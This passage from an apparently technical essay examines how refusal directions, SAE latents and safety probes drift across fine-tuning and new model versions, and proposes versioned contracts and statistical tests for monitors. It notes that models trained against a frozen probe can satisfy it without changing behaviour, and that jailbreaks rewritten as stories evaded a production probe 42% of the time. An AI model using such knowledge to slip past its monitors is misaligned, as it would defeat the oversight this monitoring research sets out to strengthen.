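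This would be hard to copy in a language model. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,097 such directions, while the Qwen Team's dictionaries for a model of that width have about 65,000 latents. Someone would also have to list the concepts before training the model, whereas researchers discover an SAE's latents only afterward.

### Holding the refusal direction in place

Researchers working on language models have mostly tried to preserve directions during fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. The data was harmless, but the models became much easier to trick into answering harmful requests. The refusal direction also turned away from its original orientation, fastest during the first pass through the data.

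Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty for changing how far each activation extends along the original refusal direction r:

loss = L_task + α Σ |r·h − r·h₀|

Here h₀ is a token's activation before fine-tuning, h is its current activation, and the sum covers all layers and all tokens of the answer. With r = (1, 0), moving an activation from (2, 1) to (2, 5) adds nothing to the loss, while moving it to (3, 1) instead adds α.

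The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty at the start, then none | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
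| Strong penalty at the start, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

Task accuracy was never more than 0.4 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Keeping the penalty strong throughout training made the models safer still but reduced the improvement on the task. Applying the strong penalty only at the start avoided this loss but required extra training, about four passes through the data for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. The safety examples account for part of the result in the last row. On Llama-2, adding them to ordinary fine-tuning without any penalty reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 35.3%.

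Du and colleagues also found that the refusal direction turned less with the penalty. This is encouraging for handles, but it doesn't show that an old monitor would keep its false-positive rate or that an old steering vector would keep its strength. A trained probe's weights usually differ from the difference of averages that ProCon protects. *RefusalGuard* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can move harmful prompts away from the region that leads to refusal, or change the region itself. If the region changes, a model could keep its old readings along r even though r no longer controls refusals as it did before.

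Other methods preserve behaviour without protecting any direction. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps a fine-tuned model's confidence in certain safety-related tokens close to the original model's. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from a limit on how far the output probabilities may move and look for the updates that most improve the task within that limit. They trained only some of the bottom and top layers of two Qwen3 models, which improved scientific reasoning and translation while preserving general abilities. These methods may be enough for people who use only a model's output, but they don't guarantee that an existing probe will still work after training.

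### Anchoring a dictionary's latents

An SAE lets developers protect many directions at once. *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (Kowsar, Medri et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, with a penalty that kept 128 latents of a frozen SAE close to their original strengths. These were the latents most active on the training text, excluding those most important for the task. A second penalty discouraged weight changes outside the directions that the task used.

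The original model answered 61.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 27.6% after ordinary LoRA training and to 43.5% with the two penalties. The score for following instructions rose from 5.8 to 6.2 out of 10. The penalties also preserved more trivia knowledge with five other fine-tuning methods, but with one of those methods the instruction score fell from 5.0 to 4.4.

Limiting the weights alone isn't enough, because the directions of different latents overlap. Suppose training is allowed to move activations only along (1, 0), and a latent we want to preserve has encoder weights (0.6, 0.8). A permitted step of length 1 still changes that latent's score by 0.6. In a test on the image model CLIP, accuracy on an unrelated task was 43.8% after fine-tuning with a strict limit on the weights, 53.1% with no protection, and 72.0% with Kowsar and colleagues' two penalties. *Preventing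 Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) had already combined limits on weights and activations to keep models safe during fine-tuning.

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, went further and constrained all 16,384 latents of a dictionary. They trained Gemma-2 9B on eight tasks in sequence and stored its activations on 200 texts from each finished task. While the model learned later tasks, each latent could move freely within an allowance, and the penalty applied only beyond it:

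penalty = max(0, |z − z_old| − σ)² / σ²

Here z is the latent's score before its threshold, and σ is the standard deviation of its stored scores. If σ is 2, a change of 1.5 in z adds no penalty and a change of 3 adds a penalty of 0.25.

By the end, the model had kept an average of 97% of its score on each task, compared with 69% without protection. It also learned new tasks as well as the unprotected model did, with an average score just after training of 0.570 compared with 0.564.

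The allowance would be too large for many monitors, though, because a shift of one standard deviation can raise a 1% false-positive rate to about 9%. The penalty also covers only the stored texts, and it holds latents at their values from the end of each task, not at their values in the original model.

### Whether old directions hold back learning

A new model may be better partly because it represents things differently, so keeping old directions could prevent some of the improvement. The lost accuracy in face search and the effect of a strong ProCon penalty both support this objection. In Kowsar and colleagues' tests on CLIP, protecting latents also reduced accuracy at reading house numbers from 89.4% to 85.8%.

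The losses are often small, however, and developers can reduce them by allowing some movement or by applying the penalty only when drift is fastest. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalises changes in latents rather than in raw activations, so the activations can move a long way as long as the latents change little.

These replies are less convincing for pretraining, where a model has to learn far more than in a short fine-tune. In BLOOM, for example, some features that served only one language were replaced by features that worked across several. A penalty that preserved an English-only feature might have slowed this change, or the model might have kept both features with little downside. Nobody can tell from fine-tuning results which is more likely.

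### What a short list leaves out

Preserving a few directions does not ensure that the others are preserved. ProCon protects one direction per layer in a space with thousands of dimensions. Someone who has fitted a private probe to an open model gets no protection unless the provider happens to preserve the direction the probe uses.

Protecting the whole dictionary would help, since a dictionary that reconstructs activations well covers most of what a probe could read. But it may be a worse tradeoff with other goals. In the CLIP test, anchoring every latent outside the task preserved 66.4% accuracy, compared with 72.0% when anchoring only the 128 most active ones. The choice of latents mattered less in Llama, where 128 random latents preserved trivia knowledge almost as well as the chosen ones (43.4% against 43.5%). Still, a list of the most active latents would probably leave out those for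 rare dangerous requests.

Compatibility training can also undermine the monitor it is supposed to preserve, because a model optimised against a frozen probe may satisfy the probe without changing the behaviour it should detect. To address this, researchers have studied refitting the probe throughout training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), this made models less harmful and more honest, and newly trained probes could still detect both properties afterwards. However, refitting changes the probe, so this approach keeps the model open to monitoring without preserving the old monitor.

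### From fine-tuning to pretraining

None of these studies pretrains a language model from scratch while preserving a large dictionary from its predecessor, and there may be no published example. Ning and colleagues come closest, but they started from a trained model that already had the features they wanted to keep.

Face search gives some reason to think a new language model could be trained to keep old directions, because compatible training doesn't require the new encoder to start from the old one's weights. But that training has to preserve only the encoder's final output, which was 128 numbers in most of those experiments. The directions used as interfaces to a language model are usually in its middle layers, and the later layers have to be able to use whatever arrangement the provider preserves there.

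The provider would also have to run the old model on at least some of the training text to know what the latents should do. If the two models were the same size, doing this for all the text would add roughly a third to the training computation, so the provider would probably use a sample. As a small first test, researchers could train Pythia-160M from a new seed with a penalty that preserves an existing dictionary at one layer, then measure how many latents still work and how much worse the model predicts text.

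## What a versioned feature contract could promise and how to test it

A provider can let directions move freely during training and still promise something to the people who rely on handles. Two companies have already offered handles to outside developers or built them into their own products. This section begins with what they promised.

### What providers have offered

In December 2024, Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched Ember, a hosted service for reading and editing the features of two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire called features Ember's "core interface". A developer could search for features by label, see which ones fired in a conversation, and change their strength, for example to make answers more concise. According to Goodfire's documentation, a program could fetch a feature by a unique identifier or by its index and the model's name. None of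 the eight methods for working with features transferred a feature from one model to another.

Goodfire also decided which features customers could see. Its *Our Approach to Safety* explains that the company removed features associated with harmful content and that safety researchers had to ask for access to them.

Goodfire reported in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) that its customers cared about moving quickly to newer models. In February 2026, it added a notice to the post saying that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Customers could still keep their latents, because Goodfire had announced open-source dictionaries for both Llama models in January 2025, but they would have to run the model and the dictionary themselves.

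Google publishes its dictionaries as files, so users don't have to depend on a hosted service. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope in July 2024 for two sizes of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) added new dictionaries for all five sizes of Gemma 3 in December 2025. To make them, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The release did not include a map from the old latents to the new ones. Google's *Gemma Scope* page says the original dictionaries remain available for Gemma 2 users.

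Each dictionary has an address that gives the model, the place in the layer, the layer number, the width and the sparsity. One example is "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small" in the release for the 4B chat model. A program can use the address to identify which dictionary a latent's number belongs to, as long as nobody replaces the file. The descriptions are less reliable. One sentence on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page wrongly attributes the dictionaries to the 270M base model, presumably because someone copied it from another page. A contract should therefore identify the exact files, for instance by checksum.

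The Gemma 3 family has some continuity. In *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that they trained each chat-model dictionary starting from the base-model one, so that researchers can compare the two directly. They also released extra seeds for some dictionaries, which lets users check whether a latent reappears. However, users can't count on the same team to make the next set. The Google DeepMind team writes in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, credited the dictionaries it listed for the 31B version of Gemma 4 to Chanin, in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, and not to Google.

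Google also uses probes in its own products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the monitors now running in Gemini. They trained the probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on nine sets of prompts, ranging from short questions to conversations and inputs of about a million tokens. All nine tests use the same model, and the paper doesn't list model updates among its limitations. Google controls both the model and the probes, so it can refit the probes for each release without promising anything to outsiders.

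In these documents, neither Goodfire nor Google promised that a handle would work on a later model.

### Four possible promises

A provider could promise to preserve a handle's index, direction or behaviour, or promise only a way to rebuild the handle. The table shows what each promise would require.

| Promise | The provider has to | The user has to |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 6159 stays latent 6159 | keep the dictionary file, or check every latent after retraining | check what the latent does on a new model |
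| A direction turns by at most 10 degrees | constrain the training of each new model | recheck thresholds and steering strengths |
| A monitor gives the promised results on a test set | rerun the test for each release and repair what fails | check that the test resembles their own traffic |
| Anyone can refit a handle by a published procedure | supply examples, code and access to activations | refit and test each handle |

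A provider can easily promise that an index will keep referring to the same feature within one model and one dictionary file. Across models, a provider with a 65,000-latent dictionary would have to make 65,000 separate promises, most about latents that nobody uses.

Anyone can check a promise about a feature's direction with a single number, but that number doesn't measure what most users need. Tsatsos's probes would have failed a ten-degree limit even though they still ranked prompts well, and some of the thresholds that Shire and Kim tested failed in models with almost identical geometry.

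Promising behaviour is closer to what users need, and leaves the provider free to use another layer or kind of probe. But the promise means little unless the contract specifies which prompts it covers. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Reflection AI's large model Beam and set its thresholds to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions in their validation data. With the same model and thresholds, the probe flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions from another source and 2.00% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 11.48% of harmless conversations about security. A user whose customers are mostly security professionals would get many more false alarms than they would expect from a promise based on ordinary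 traffic.

A refitting procedure doesn't guarantee a particular result, but it can help people whose handles the provider doesn't know about. The amount of text they would have to run through the new model depends on the probe. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 examples, whereas Alfano and colleagues used 52,387 conversations containing 2.1 billion tokens. The text can be reused. Some of the conversations in the Beam training data came from other models, and the team ran the recorded text through Beam to get activations. The procedure also has to specify how to choose the seed, because two teams that each train a single probe from the same examples could get noticeably different monitors. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data.

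A provider can combine the last two promises by promising behaviour for the monitors it runs and a procedure for everyone else's. If its monitors return raw scores, some users will choose their own cutoffs, as Hyrum's law predicts, and the next refit will break those cutoffs even if the official threshold still works. Returning a yes or no avoids this, as does returning a score with a fixed meaning, such as the share of harmless test prompts that score higher.

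### Numbering the handle instead of the model

Under semantic versioning, a quantised model could count as a patch, a fine-tuned one as a minor version and a new base model as a major version. This scheme fits the average results for probes fairly well, but individual results much less well. Quantisation rarely does a probe much harm, fine-tuning often does, and a probe usually needs at least a translation to work on a model trained from scratch.

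Quantisation counts as a patch release only for some handles. When Duan rounded weights to 4 bits by the simplest method, fewer than 15% of the SAE latents survived, so the same release could be a breaking change for someone who relies on latents but harmless for someone who uses a probe.

Fine-tuning is hard to place in the versioning scheme because its effect on monitors and probes varies. A minor version is supposed to be compatible, yet turning the Mistral base model into a chat model raised one monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Some probes change little after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos built probes from angles to anchor texts across six layers. After small refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, these probes lost at most 0.012 AUROC on average, and none went stale.

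Some probes still work after a large change in a model's weights, but others degrade. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model will get a task right, then tested them on later checkpoints of the same pretraining run. One type of probe, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while the AUROC of another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

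Whether a change is compatible thus depends on the handle as well as the model, so it makes more sense to give each handle its own version number. The declared API would be the handle's definition and its promised test results:

- The provider raises the patch number when it resets a threshold or refits a probe and the results stay within the promised limits.
- It raises the minor number when it adds something, such as support for another language.
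- It raises the major number when it changes what counts as harmful, loosens a limit or withdraws the handle.

A new base model might then need only a patch version if the provider has refitted the monitor and it passes, while even a small fine-tune would require a major version if nobody can repair the monitor afterward. Each handle version would also list the exact model versions on which it has passed.

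This scheme requires a test for every handle at every release, which is a lot of testing for a provider with hundreds of handles. Duan recommends using a predictor to choose which probes to check first, but not as a substitute for checking. He trained it on facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the probe's layer, its original accuracy and how far apart the two groups of activations were. For a family of updates left out of its training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, compared with 0.58 for the best method based on simple averages.

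### Testing a 1% false-alarm rate

Suppose a provider promises that a monitor for harmful requests will flag 1% of harmless prompts. Before a release, it runs 1,000 harmless prompts through the new model and counts how many the monitor flags. It should expect about 10. But the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(n p (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

so a monitor that is working perfectly will usually flag between 4 and 16. With 5,000 prompts, the expected count is 50, give or take 14, which corresponds to a rate between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

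A provider could accept any count in the usual range. The next table shows how often a monitor would pass at several actual false-alarm rates.

| True rate | Passes with 1,000 prompts (4 to 16 flags) | Passes with 5,000 prompts (36 to 64 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 2% |
| 1% | 96% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 66% | 11% |
| 2% | 22% | less than 0.1% |

With 1,000 prompts, a monitor that raises twice as many false alarms as promised would still pass about one time in five. A false alarm rate that is too low also matters, because it probably means the monitor has started to miss harmful prompts.

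This rule also favors the monitor, because a small sample makes passing easier. A stricter contract would promise a limit, say 1.5%, and require evidence that the true rate is below it. With 5,000 prompts, the monitor could flag at most 60. A monitor with a true rate of 1.5% would pass only about 4% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 93% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, the monitor could flag at most 8, and one with a true rate of 1% would fail two times out of three. Under the stricter contract, a provider that wants its releases to pass has a reason to collect more prompts.

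Measuring lower false-alarm rates requires far larger samples. None of the three text classifiers that Alfano and colleagues tested raised a false alarm on 3,217 harmless coding sessions at the stricter setting, but the 95% interval for the true rate still extends up to 0.12%. At a rate of 0.1%, a test would need 50,000 prompts to produce an expected 50 false alarms.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. We learn much less from 5,000 prompts written from 50 templates than from 5,000 written by different users, because the monitor will tend to flag all or none of the prompts from a given template. The prompts must also be separate from those used to set the threshold.

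The contract needs to specify whether the 1% false-alarm rate applies to prompts or to whole sessions. If a session has 20 prompts and each independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless sessions will have at least one. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by session because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

Testing on long prompts takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues had 33,132 harmless short prompts but only 812 long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their selected probe flagged about 10 of the long prompts (1.23%), so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.3%. Narrowing that range would require more long prompts, and running even these 812 through a new model means processing more than 700 million tokens.

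Who gets blocked can also change even when the totals match. If the old and new versions each flag 50 of the same 5,000 prompts but have only 20 in common, the new version blocks 30 harmless requests that the old one allowed. The provider can find these cases without any extra runs if it keeps the old results for each prompt.

The test should run on the software that will serve the model in production, because that software can cause errors even when neither the model nor the probe has changed. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a tool for running probes on live models, explains that serving software saves time by processing tokens from many users' requests together, and that each request's position in the batch changes at every step. If the software matches a position to the wrong request, one user's probe score can be assigned to another.

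### Harmful prompts and steering

A monitor that flags nothing raises no false alarms, so the test also needs harmful prompts with reliable labels. If a monitor used to catch 75% of harmful prompts, a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. That is barely small enough to detect the drop of almost five points that Shire and Kim found between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. A sample of 2,000 reduces the margin to about two points. Running the same prompts through both versions also helps, because the provider can then examine the prompts that only the old version caught.

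The provider should report the miss rate for each kind of attack separately. The Gemini probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The test included so many more known jailbreaks that the pooled miss rate would have been about 3.4%. A new version could get much worse at detecting the rewritten attacks without changing the pooled rate much.

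To test a steering vector, the provider has to generate text with it, because neither the vector's direction nor a matching probe shows whether steering still works. The provider also has to generate text without steering in each version, as a baseline. Suppose a vector for brevity used to shorten answers from an average of 80 tokens to 50. In the new version, answers average 60 tokens without steering and 45 with it. The steered answers are shorter than before, but the vector now removes 15 tokens instead of 30, which is half its earlier effect.

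Tests should also cover more than one steering strength. Goodfire showed its users how average answer length changed as steering toward conciseness increased. Repeating this measurement for each release would show whether an old setting still gives the expected result or users have to steer more strongly. A contract might require a new version to keep at least 80% of the old effect at the promised strength.

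The same run can check for side effects. The provider would score the steered answers for coherence and accuracy, and also try a random vector of the same length to rule out the possibility that any disruption of the model would produce the same effect. The contract should set limits on side effects as well as specify the main effect, because two vectors can change a trait by the same amount but produce text of very different quality.

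Some tools combine reading and steering. In one of Goodfire's examples, a program detected a jailbreak pattern and then strengthened the model's refusal feature. Such a tool needs a reading test and a steering test, followed by a test of the whole tool, because a slightly weaker detector and a slightly weaker steering vector may together let through many more attacks.

### When to repair, refit or retire a monitor

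The contract should settle in advance what happens if a monitor fails, because by the time it does, everyone will be in a hurry to release the model. A workable rule for a monitor would be:

1. If only the false-alarm rate is wrong, reset the threshold on a separate set of harmless prompts and test again.
2. If the monitor still catches too few harmful prompts after the reset, fit an alignment map or refit the probe, then reset the threshold and test again.
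3. If a refitted probe fails too, try another layer or another kind of probe.
4. If that doesn't work, retire the monitor and tell its users.

Duan proposes a similar sequence for probes, starting with the repairs that need no labels. In his tests, an alignment map was always enough, so the later steps remain largely untried. A provider that still has labelled examples might reasonably skip the map and refit the probe.

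Every extra attempt gives a bad monitor another chance to pass by luck. Under the stricter rule above, a monitor with a true rate of 1.5% passes about 4% of the time. If a provider tried ten repairs that all left the rate at 1.5%, and tested each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passed would be about one in three. The provider should therefore keep a final set of prompts to use only once, after choosing a repair.

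Users also need to know what the system does while a monitor is not working. *Undercurrent* lets operators choose between failing open, which lets requests through unchecked, and failing closed, which blocks them. Failing closed seems right for a monitor that guards against catastrophic misuse, but excessive for one that adjusts the tone of an answer. A third option builds on the cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe, in which a probe handles the clear cases and a language model reads the text of the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total. After an update, a provider could send a much larger share to the language model until the probe has passed its test.

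A notice period for retiring a monitor helps only if the provider keeps running the old model with the old monitor until the period ends. For hosted models, the notice period that providers already give before retiring a model would be a natural minimum.

### Whether internals should stay private

Someone who agrees with Parnas could object to any feature contract, arguing that a provider should promise only what its model does and keep the activations private, so that it can change them whenever it finds a better design. Users who want to catch harmful requests can have a second language model read the text instead. Duan acknowledges that text monitors are easier to reuse when the model changes.

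The evidence partly supports this objection. In the Gemini study, a text classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than the selected probe (2.04% versus 2.64%). On single requests about cybersecurity, all three text classifiers that Alfano and colleagues tested did better than their probe when few false alarms were allowed. They also flagged fewer of the harmless coding sessions.

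One reply is that probes use much less compute than text classifiers. Kramár and colleagues put the saving at more than 10,000-fold, and the Beam probe reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users when the probe had its own processor. This is a good practical reason to use probes, but it would matter less if text classifiers came to need little enough compute.

More fundamentally, activations can contain information that the output doesn't show. Researchers have used probes to detect whether a model treats a statement as true, and to detect models with a backdoor, which behave badly only after a certain trigger. A text monitor can't detect the backdoor until the trigger appears.

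The result that looks best for probes doesn't support this reply. In long sessions where a model works with software tools, the Beam probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. But the probe learned from labels that other language models produced by reading the text, so a careful enough reader could have found the same harm there. The text monitor was also a general-purpose model that read each passage once, whereas the probe had trained on more than a million labelled passages. The evidence for hidden information comes mainly from probes for truth and backdoors, and the backdoor results come largely from models that researchers built to misbehave.

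A provider can accept much of the objection and still support monitoring by promising how a monitor behaves and keeping the activations it uses private. The monitor then works like one of Parnas's modules, so the provider can move it to another layer without telling anyone. But users have to trust the provider's choice of what to monitor, much as Ember's customers could search only the features that Goodfire had left in.

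That may be acceptable for a company that wants fewer harmful answers, but an outside auditor who suspects that the provider's own monitor is missing something needs to fit a different monitor. To do this, the auditor needs activations from the new model, an exact description of how the provider records them, and access to the old model for long enough to compare the two. Anyone can arrange this for a model with open weights, but for a hosted model the provider decides whether to allow it.
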